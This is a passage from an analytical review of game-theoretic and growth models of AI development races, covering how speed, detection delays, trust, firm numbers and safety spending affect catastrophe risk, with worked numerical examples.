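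In their simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year, today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and the hazard begins to fall about 25 years from now. These numbers are illustrative and based partly on standard economic estimates. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent, and an immediate leap of ten years' worth of technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit is small because the leap only skips ten years at a low hazard.

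The result is less clear for transition risk. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If society does not respond, acceleration lowers total risk when ζ is below 1, has no effect when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. In the table above, the fixed transition risk corresponds to ζ = 1, and the riskier large jumps correspond to ζ = 2.

Acceleration can lower risk even at some values above 1 if a planner responds by spending more on safety, which is more worthwhile when more experiments run at once. But this relies on one safety measure covering all the experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at every laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

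In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". They add that this rate can be finite if transition risk grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). For example, suppose the state hazard is a constant s and the transition hazard is cv², where v is the speed of progress. The total hazard per unit of technology is then s/v + cv, which is lowest at a speed of √(s/c) (own calculation). The safest speed therefore rises with the state hazard s and falls as experiments become riskier (higher c).

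In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, risk is lowest at a middling speed, whereas in the racing formula it is highest at a middling speed. The models differ mainly when progress is slow. Developers in the racing formula start at a safe level, and safety improves while they wait. In the basic model, the world is already dangerous and only better technology can make it safer, so slow progress prolongs the danger.

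### Objections to the case for speed

A reply to the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that stagnation might be better than going through the dangerous period if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is high. On the 2024 simulation's figures, a permanent freeze at today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as continued growth carries in total (own calculation). A freeze is therefore worse only for someone who cares about survival over many centuries.

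A temporary pause does much less harm. A ten-year pause at the same hazard would lower the chance of long-term survival from 65 to about 64.4 percent if nothing improved in the meantime. The pause would raise that chance overall if safety work during it reduced the remaining cumulative hazard by more than about 2.3 percent (own calculation). The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether safety can improve while other technology is paused. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) assumes that it can. Scaling up slowly allows time to learn about a technology's risks and to build institutions or technical fixes, and harms may be harder to mitigate once the technology is in large-scale use. In the racing formula, a higher m would then lower g, which makes fast progress more dangerous (own inference).

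The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the paper for tying risk to consumption. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks the worst risks more plausibly come from the growth of technology, in which case the model gives little reason to expect them to fall. In the 2024 version, the hazard rises with technology unless society acts, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism. It does correct the source of risk, but the fall in risk still depends on a planner making good choices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse the result, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal.

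They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because faster growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. The business blog 2PM omits these qualifications when it concludes from the revised version that caution should mean steering rather than braking. If a lab could slow capability research while safety research continued, doing so would be a form of steering.

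Competition is the most serious difficulty in applying the argument to an AI race. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, one commenter argued that fear of falling behind can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people become. A planner choosing for the whole world has no rival and so lacks this fear. Growth does not make firms more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game either. As capability grows, the firms' profits and their potential gains from racing rise in the same proportion, so the cutoffs for pacing never change.

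*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026, draft) combines growth with competition. If racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually become rich enough to stop racing, but the outcome is still often worse than it could be. Wealth can therefore make rivals more cautious in some models, but only if they survive long enough to become rich.

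## How speed interacts with delays in seeing what a rival does

In the pacing game, a firm gains nothing by breaking away from a joint slowdown because its rival notices at once and races too. Real developers, however, learn of each other's progress late. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. That paper studies what happens when a firm learns late that its rival has stopped. An extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers the case where rivals see a new model only on its release.

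### A race that ends when both firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms start level, and each decides only when to stop development. Stopping is permanent because rebuilding teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from what it has built, but a rival that carries on erodes them. Disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still developing, as if it happens when the frontier crosses some unknown level.

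Each small step forward raises all of a firm's later profits by some proportion but carries a small chance of destroying them. The firm continues as long as the proportional gain is larger than that chance. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because the firm earns profits while it develops and so postpones nothing.

This comparison gives a floor and a ceiling for the frontier. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point, a case Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist. The ceiling is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival would stay at its current capability. Such a firm is too optimistic, because it expects each further step to put it ahead.

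The ceiling holds because each firm can see when the other stops. Suppose both reach the ceiling and one stops. The other then stops too, because at the ceiling another step isn't worthwhile even against a rival that has stopped. Each firm can therefore end the danger by stopping. If it continues, it does no better than it would against a rival that has stopped, which is worse than stopping itself. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, since each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

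The floor holds because the last firm still developing has a rival whose level is between the starting point and its own. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so this firm has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The two firms also cannot stop together below the ceiling, because each would rather go a little further alone.

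The main example is a contest for market share. A firm with capability x competes for a prize proportional to e^(0.3x), and its share of that prize depends on how far it is ahead or behind. A parameter γ sets how strongly the share responds to this gap. When γ is 1, firms with equal capability get half each, and a firm one unit ahead gets 73 percent. The hazard per unit of capability is 0.2e^(0.4x), so each unit is more dangerous than the one before.

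With γ = 1, a small step by one of two level firms raises its profits at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 from the larger prize and 0.5 from the larger share. The hazard reaches 0.8 at a capability of ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5, which is the ceiling. The monopolist's gain at capability x is 0.3 + 1/(e^x + 1), which shrinks as x rises because there is less market share left to win. It equals the hazard at a capability of about 1.9, which is the floor. The cumulative hazard up to capability x is 0.5(e^(0.4x) − 1), so the disaster probability is about 44 percent at the floor and 78 percent at the ceiling (own calculation).

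In this example, every subgame perfect equilibrium reaches the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this happens whenever a firm would rather stop at the ceiling with its rival than stop first at any earlier point. With γ = 1, that condition holds at any discount rate (own calculation). The minimum disaster risk is therefore 78 percent, even though both firms are rational and see everything.

Both firms would prefer to stop much sooner if they could commit to stopping together. When they advance side by side, neither gains market share, so profits grow at a rate of only 0.3. Their best common stopping point is about 1.0, where the disaster probability is 22 percent. The table shows how the bounds change with the strength of the rivalry (own calculation).

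| Response of market share to capability (γ) | Floor | Ceiling | Disaster risk at the floor | Disaster risk at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 31% | 98% |

If capability does not affect market share, firms stop where both would want to. As rivalry gets stronger, the ceiling always rises, but the floor rises at first and then falls, because when rivalry is very strong a firm that is well ahead already has nearly the whole market. When γ is above about 1.8, Fudenberg and Koh also find equilibria in which the firms stop at different levels, both below the ceiling.

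### Reaching the same stopping point sooner

If firms advance at speed m instead of 1, while the profit gain and the hazard per unit of capability stay the same, both become m times as large per year. The firm compares the two, so m cancels and neither the floor nor the ceiling moves. With γ = 1, firms that develop twice as fast reach a capability of 3.5 in half the time, with the same 78 percent probability of disaster (own calculation).

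If the hazard is fixed per year instead, doubling the speed halves the hazard per unit of capability, but the firms respond by going further, and the ceiling rises from 3.5 to 5.2. If the firms still stopped at 3.5, the disaster probability would fall from 78 to 53 percent. At the new ceiling it is 83 percent, because going further adds slightly more risk than the shorter exposure removes. As progress gets even faster, the probability at the ceiling keeps rising towards 86 percent (own calculation).

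The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped, so stopping does less to reduce risk. A firm then weighs the gain from a further step against the hazard the step adds, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. In the market share example with γ = 1, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the gain from a step is 0.8, so their formula gives no ceiling at any speed (own calculation).

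They also consider the case in which each active firm adds its own hazard, as in Gan's model. The ceiling then depends on the hazard from one firm developing alone. The extra danger from a second firm does not lower the ceiling, because the last firm still developing no longer faces that danger.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. During that delay, the firm that stopped first loses profits as its rival advances, and the danger continues because the frontier is still moving.

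Fudenberg and Koh work this out for the profit function of the pacing game, e^(αA − βB), with a constant hazard λ that is larger than α. With immediate news, both firms would stop at once. For a given delay, the payoffs per unit of current profit are:

- Both race forever: 1/(r + λ − α + β)
- One firm stops and its rival never finds out: 1/(r + λ + β)
- Both have stopped: 1/r

A firm that stops first starts with the second payoff and moves up to the third if the news arrives before a disaster. Racing forever is an equilibrium when this gamble is worth no more than the first payoff, which happens when

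ω ≤ rα/(λ − α + β)

In the illustration, the discount rate r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Racing is worth about 1.2 and a joint stop is worth 10. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 15 units of time. The firms are so patient, and the race is so dangerous, that even a small chance that the rival will respond in time justifies stopping first. With a discount rate of 1 instead of 0.1, an average delay of 1.5 units would be enough to make racing forever an equilibrium (own calculation).

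With any shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. With a longer delay, racing forever is an equilibrium, but so is stopping together at the start. A firm that expects its rival to stop now gets 10 by stopping too and less by carrying on until the news arrives. When each firm is sure the other is rational, a delay therefore raises the maximum disaster risk in this example but leaves the minimum at zero.

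Even when firms learn fairly quickly what a rival does, they may go past the ceiling, because each would like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that they don't go far past it. With an average delay of 0.01, outlasting the rival is worth only about 0.07, while every unit of time that both spend racing lowers each one's payoff by 7.5 (own calculation), so neither keeps racing for long in the hope that the other will stop. When news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most of the order of 1/ω, so it goes to zero as the delay does.

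Speed matters here because the frontier moves by m/ω during an average delay. With a delay of 0.01, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the expected overshoot is at most 0.18 units of capability, so the disaster risk is at most 16 percent. If progress is twice as fast and the hazard per unit of capability is unchanged, these limits rise to 0.44 units and 36 percent (own calculation). The actual overshoot could be much smaller.

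Faster progress has a different effect on the delay needed to make racing forever an equilibrium. If the hazard is fixed per unit of capability, α, β and λ all grow in proportion to m when measured per year, so m cancels out of the condition above. A firm that stops first falls further behind before its rival notices, but endless racing is also more dangerous per year, and these two effects offset exactly. If the hazard is fixed per year, the firm still falls further behind but the yearly danger does not rise, so a shorter delay is enough to sustain endless racing (own calculation).

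### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

A firm may also fear that its rival would keep racing whatever happened. Fudenberg and Koh model this by giving each firm a chance of being a type that never stops. They call the remaining probability, p, the rival's perceived rationality, referred to here as trust. Trust matters because a rational firm has two ways to end the race, and they require different amounts of it.

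Both firms can stop together at an expected moment. The temptation is then to keep racing until news arrives that the rival really has stopped. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows when it finds out. With the values above and an average delay of two units of time, the outcomes are as follows (own calculation from their formulas):

- If trust is below about 9 percent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
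- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by stopping first. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, with a probability of at most 24 percent when trust is 30 percent and 4 percent when trust is 50 percent.

The thresholds are low because this race is so dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1 and the average delay were one unit of time, firms would need 58 percent trust to stop together, compared with 12 percent in the original example (own calculation).

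Faster news about a rival makes it easier to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it makes stopping together harder, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. A moderate increase in transparency can therefore do harm even when a larger one would help. If trust is about 8 percent, rational firms can stop together when the average delay is longer than 2.3 units of time. When the delay is between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race forever in every equilibrium. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Even with immediate news, Fudenberg and Koh's formula guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 30 percent (own calculation).

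A monitoring scheme that halves the delay could thus make matters worse if it leaves the firms in the middle range. This is a danger only when trust is low, because firms that are confident in each other can stop together at any of these delays.

Faster progress can raise or lower the trust that firms need, depending on the kind of hazard they face. The table uses the same example, with an average delay of one unit of time. Its second column gives the average delay at which racing forever becomes an equilibrium for firms that trust each other fully (own calculation).

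| Case | Delay that sustains endless racing | Capability gained in an average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 15 | 1.0 | 12% | 11% |
| 50% faster, same hazard per unit of capability | 15 | 1.5 | 7% | 10% |
| 50% faster, same hazard per unit of time | 8.3 | 1.5 | 27% | 19% |

In the middle row, each month of racing is more dangerous, so waiting for confirmation is riskier and firms are more willing to stop. In the bottom row, profits grow faster but a month of racing is no more dangerous than before, so racing is more tempting.

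### Leads that build up in secret

The other kind of delay is in seeing a rival's progress. In an extension of the pacing game, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm releases each model a fixed time L after developing it. Before release, the model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. Both firms have been pacing, so their released models are exactly at the safety threshold.

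A firm that breaks away can now race for a period L before its rival sees anything unusual. If the rival then races too, the gap stops growing, but it never closes. The firm has gained a permanent lead of

L(m − g)

which is larger when the delay is longer, when top speed is higher or when safety advances more slowly.

Whether the hidden lead matters depends on the hazard (Proposition 4 of the paper). The cutoffs are the same two as before:

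- When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing at any delay.
- When it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing at every delay. The danger deters a firm from breaking away even if its rival would never respond.
- In between, they can sustain pacing only up to a longest tolerable delay, L*. This result also requires that the hazard never exceed the upper cutoff, however far the frontier is above the threshold.

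With a constant hazard λ0, L* has a simple formula. Let U be the value of racing against a rival that never notices and keeps pacing:

U = 1/(r − αm + βg + λ0)

The payoff from breaking away is R(0), the value of a joint race, if the delay is zero, and it rises towards U as the delay grows. It equals the value of pacing, P(0), when

L* = U × ln[(U − R(0))/(U − P(0))]

The table applies this to the constant-hazard example from earlier sections, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a hazard of 0.3 and time measured in decades (own calculation).

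| Top speed m | Longest tolerable delay, r = 5 | Longest tolerable delay, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.65 | Any | Any |
| 0.66 | 4.6 years | 38 years |
| 0.70 | 18 months | 13 years |
| 0.75 | 6 months | 4 years |
| 0.80 | Zero | Zero |
| Above 0.80 | No pacing even without delay | No pacing even without delay |

The tolerable delay shrinks quickly as top speed rises, and this pattern carries over to AI companies even though the delays themselves, like the head starts calculated earlier, are not estimates for them. Raising top speed from 0.66 to 0.75, an increase of about 14 percent, cuts the tolerable delay by about nine-tenths. At a top speed of 0.70, a delay of 18 months lets a firm build a hidden lead of only 0.03, but that raises its profit about 6 percent above what it would have earned by pacing, which is enough to make the firm indifferent between pacing and breaking away.

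Speeding up safety research by the same factor as capability does not solve this problem if the hazard per year stays the same. At a top speed of 0.64 and a safety speed of 0.5, firms can pace whatever the delay. If both speeds double, firms with r = 5 can pace only if the delay is no longer than about two months (own calculation), because the difference between the two speeds also doubles and a hidden lead builds up twice as fast.

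In this extension, joint racing is an equilibrium at every delay and every hazard, even above the upper cutoff, where Theorem 1 ruled it out as a Markov perfect equilibrium. The extension uses Nash equilibrium, which is a looser standard. The negative result for low hazards is therefore stronger, since pacing fails even by that standard. The positive result for high hazards is weaker because it relies on a strategy of pacing whatever the rival does, and Fudenberg and Koh do not show that a firm would want to keep pacing after its rival had broken away.

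They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. For example, a firm could let an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses AI models, follow the work from inside the company, so that a rival would see a breakaway sooner. According to their result, this helps only at intermediate hazards, because at low hazards the firms would race even if they could see each other's progress.

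The assumption that an unreleased model is harmless also matters, because companies already use models internally before releasing them, and a disaster could start there. That possibility would make breaking away in secret less attractive, since the firm would put its current profits at risk during the delay. But the frontier could also be above the threshold for a period L before anyone outside the firm knew (own inference).

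*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement to restrain AI development in which a rival needs time to detect a breach and then time to put a response in place. The time available for both shrinks as the stock of computing power grows. In every variant of the model that leaves any time at all, less is left after 24 months than at the start. A lead adds time, because a follower that breaks the agreement must first catch up.

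The pacing game gives a rough measure of that time. If a leader keeps to the safety speed g while a follower a distance G behind secretly races at the top speed m, the follower catches up after G/(m − g). With a gap of 0.05, a top speed of 0.70 and a safety speed of 0.5, this takes two and a half years. If both speeds double, it takes fifteen months (own calculation). An inspection system that needs eighteen months to detect a breach and organise a response would be fast enough at the original speeds but too slow if they doubled.

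## How speed and safety compete for the same resources

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, the safety threshold rises by itself, without using any of the firms' resources. To improve safety, real developers have to use computing power, researchers or time that could have made their systems more capable. When a model includes that choice, the rate of progress is no longer an input. Both the rate and the risk result from how developers divide their resources.

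### More firms, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

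They also find that firms expect to gain from AGI only while their number is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A small model shows how this can happen. It is an own construction with invented numbers, and its equations are not the paper's. Each of n firms puts a share θ of its resources into speed, which sets its chance per unit of time of reaching AGI. If it gets there first, the probability of disaster is θ. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 0.5. At the moment when some firm succeeds, a firm that doesn't yet know which one it is expects

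(1 − θ)/n − 0.5θ

The first term, a firm's chance of winning safely, shrinks as more firms compete, while the second, its loss from a disaster, stays the same because everyone suffers the full loss. The table gives the equilibrium for two levels of resources. With scarce resources, a firm that put everything into speed would have a success rate equal to its discount rate. With plentiful resources, its success rate would be ten times as high.

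| Number of firms | Expected value to each firm when one succeeds (scarce resources) | Disaster risk, scarce resources | Disaster risk, plentiful resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 31% | 27% |
| 4 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | −0.10 | 36% | 37% |

The critical number is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss. Here it is four, but it would be three if a firm would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. If the industry's total resources are instead held fixed at the amount that eight firms have in the scarce case, the risk rises from 19 percent with one firm to 36 percent with eight.

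The last two columns reproduce another of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers disaster risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above. In the small model, this happens because a firm that wins now gives up the value of continuing the race. With few firms, that value is positive, and more resources increase it by bringing the prize closer, so each firm has less reason to skimp on safety in order to win at once. With many firms, the value is negative, because the expected loss from a rival's disaster outweighs the expected gain from winning later. More resources bring that disaster closer, so each firm tries harder to win first.

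Limiting computing power could therefore raise risk in an industry with few firms and lower it in one with many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. According to UChicago Harris, the model also provides a case for a publicly funded project that puts safety first, and in the model a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

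An earlier model by one of the same economists gives the opposite result for the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player deploys its own version of a technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions give a player a better chance of winning a prize, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses. With N equal players, the gain from loosening slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. Polborn concludes that the danger is greatest with two rivals, because a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field.

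However, each player also has less to lose in a larger field, since its chance of winning the prize is smaller. With both effects included, going from two players to three reduces the temptation to loosen restrictions only if the most reckless player values the prize less than it fears the catastrophe (own calculation). The two models also differ in that restrictions in the earlier one use no resources, so there is no pool for extra firms to divide.

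### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models three labs that each divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The takeoff period is the time between AI automating machine learning engineering (capability 0) and AI surpassing human scientists in every domain (capability 1). Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and research has diminishing returns, so four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of progress. Cutting a lab's research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

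At capability F, with a stock of safety knowledge S, the hazard rate is

(h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state risk of having a system with capability F, and k(F) is the transition risk of each step beyond that level. Safety knowledge reduces both risks.

Slowing down has two effects on the cumulative hazard. Labs reach each capability level with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer exposed to the hazard at each level. Gan combines these effects into the value of a month, which is how much the cumulative hazard falls when takeoff lasts one month longer. When half of all computing power goes to capability research, the extra knowledge lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so the value of a month is about 0.083 (the difference is due to rounding).

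The value of an extra month can be negative. This happens if safety research achieves nothing, because delay then only adds exposure. It also happens if there is no transition risk and the state risk is the same at every capability level. The danger on a given date then depends only on how much safety research labs have done by that date, so taking longer leaves the earlier months as dangerous as they were and adds another one at the end. Neither racing labs nor an industry acting together would then want to slow down.

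### Why three labs race

In Gan's baseline, a lab that arrives a month sooner gains 0.0025 of its payoff from discounting and 0.025 from better odds of winning the commercial prize, for a total of 0.0275. A catastrophe would hit all three labs, but each counts only its own third of the loss. So a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least three times that total, or about 0.083.

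A rule that sets the same research share for every lab changes both parts of this calculation. No lab gains on another, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, and the calculation now includes all three labs' losses. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it saves at least 0.0025. The table shows these two cases and the two in between.

| Case | Hazard a month must save | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
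|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts the whole loss but competes for the prize | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months (own calculation) | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

How much of the risk comes from the contest for the prize depends on whether labs count the whole loss. If the contest is removed first, while labs still ignore two-thirds of the loss, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs already count the whole loss, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33 to 5.8 percent, which is 39 percent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The results differ so much because ignoring two-thirds of the loss triples the weight of every private gain from speed, including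 the prize, so the two effects multiply.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan assumes the 50 percent research share. He then chooses how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival so that 50 percent is an equilibrium. With that choice, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The choice also partly builds in the contest's importance, because the contest has to account for whatever part of the gap speed discounting and the neglected losses cannot. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average.

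The common rule brings research close to a halt, with a research share of only 0.06 percent. Labs finish within six years only because their computing power has by then grown about 2,900-fold (own calculation). The wait is this long because the labs lose so little by waiting. Their payoffs leave out revenue from customers, and they discount the prize by only 3 percent a year. The payoffs also leave out the public's losses, and including them would favour an even longer wait. If the rule may add at most 12 months, the best possible result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent risk.

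If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule's. In the baseline, rivals don't respond to small cuts at all, and if the prize were smaller they would speed up. A credible commitment to caution therefore does less to make rivals cautious here than in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

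Better safety research lowers the risk, but labs use some of the improvement to go faster. Suppose each month of safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge. If the labs kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the racing risk to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. In this model, safety audits that don't limit speed, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, would not remove the incentive to race.

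If labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the frontier they all share. The labs would therefore choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

In Gan's model, adding labs also makes each lab race harder. Two labs each put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, with a 53 percent risk, while four or five put in as much as they can, with an 81 percent risk. Each new lab brings its own computing power, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model the labs share a fixed pool. Gan also assumes that adding labs doesn't raise the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new lab does add its own hazard, each lab may slow down as the field grows,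 though the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one lab to five.

### Shorter and longer takeoff periods

The length of the takeoff period is uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, and their 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. In an appendix table, he varies the length from 9 to 36 months while keeping the reward for arriving early at its baseline level.

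| Takeoff period at the baseline research share | Research share when racing | Takeoff period when racing | Risk when racing | Takeoff period under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 74 months | 4.8% |
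| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

When technology allows a faster takeoff, labs also choose to race harder. Gan assumes the same 75 percent risk at the baseline research share for every takeoff length, so a shorter takeoff concentrates that risk in fewer months, and speeding up avoids more exposure per month. At 50 percent research, the exposure avoided is 0.064 a month with a 9-month takeoff, compared with 0.026 with an 18-month one, while the value of the knowledge lost hardly changes. The net value of an extra month is therefore about 0.046 with the shorter takeoff, down from 0.083 (own calculation), so labs have less reason to wait. Because the risk is fixed at 75 percent, the table shows only how labs and rule-makers respond to a faster takeoff, not whether it is more dangerous in itself.

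If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, Gan cannot fit his baseline, because no reward for arriving early makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. With a 9-month takeoff, the value of a month of delay peaks at a research share of 16 percent and falls at higher shares. Suppose Gan sets the reward so that the gain from speed exactly balances the danger at 50 percent. A lab that goes slightly faster finds that further speed adds less danger than before, so it keeps speeding up until it reaches the 95 percent limit. A lab that goes slightly slower finds that each month of delay saves more than the last, so it keeps slowing down. A 50 percent share is therefore worse for the lab than any nearby share. The assumed research share fails here, but that doesn't mean racing stops, as the first two rows of the table show.

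### A loss that drops out of the decision

In Gan's model, labs hold back somewhat because a catastrophe would cost them their own stakes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of that loss does not affect how much labs hold back. The paper's model belongs to the real options literature, which treats an investment as something a firm may delay. Here, delay gives labs time for safety research. After a time τ of this research, the probability p that AGI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of safety learning.

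Two players each decide when to deploy. Suppose the winner takes everything. If AGI is worth V, deployment costs I and a disaster costs each player D, the payoffs are

- to the player who deploys: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- to the player who doesn't: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss, (1 − p)D, appears in both payoffs, so moving first is better whenever pV exceeds I, however large D is. But moving first has a positive payoff only when pV exceeds I + (1 − p)D. The paper calls the range of V between these two thresholds the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

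For example, let I be 10, D be 200 and p be 80 percent. Players deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but the player who deploys doesn't break even until it is worth 62.5. If AGI is worth 40, the player who deploys expects −18 and the one who waits expects −40. Each would rather deploy first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

A planner who cares about both players counts the loss twice and waits until pV exceeds I + 2(1 − p)D. The table shows how the three thresholds change as safety research advances (own calculation).

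| Probability that AGI is safe | Value at which players deploy | Value at which the first mover breaks even | Value at which a planner deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 | 220.0 | 420.0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 12.1 | 14.1 |

The gap between the planner's threshold and the players' is 2D(1 − p)/p. It shrinks from 400 to about 4 as p rises from 50 to 99 percent, and disappears when safety is certain. Safety research narrows the gap by making early deployment less harmful. It doesn't make the players more patient, since their threshold also falls slightly.

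The outcome depends on how far safety research has got by the time AGI is valuable enough to deploy. Suppose AGI's value starts at 5 and grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, while λ, the speed of safety learning, is 0.5 a year. The players deploy after about 4.1 years, with a 13 percent probability of disaster. If the value grows at 40 percent a year, they deploy after about 2.6 years and the probability is 28 percent. If safety learning also doubles in speed, they deploy after 2.1 years and the probability is 13 percent again (own calculation). In this model, the risk therefore depends on the ratio between the two speeds, not on how fast they both are.

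The real-options setting affects the paper's thresholds less than it might seem to. The paper lets V fluctuate at random, but it derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the single moment of deployment. They don't include the value of keeping the option open or the rival's reaction to a player who waits.

### When a shared loss does restrain

In most of the other models here, the prospect of a shared disaster slows developers down. The difference lies in what a developer believes will happen if it holds back. Let a be the probability of disaster if it moves and b the probability if it doesn't. Moving is better when

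(1 − a)V − I > (a − b)D

The shared loss matters only through the difference between a and b (own derivation). With the values from the example above and a at 20 percent, the threshold for moving changes as follows.

| Probability of disaster if the player holds back | Value at which it moves |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 |
| 10% | 37.5 |
| 20% | 12.5 |
| 30% | Any value, even zero |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes the third row. If one player doesn't deploy, the other does, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that doesn't strike first survives. Nuclear deterrence fits the first row, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

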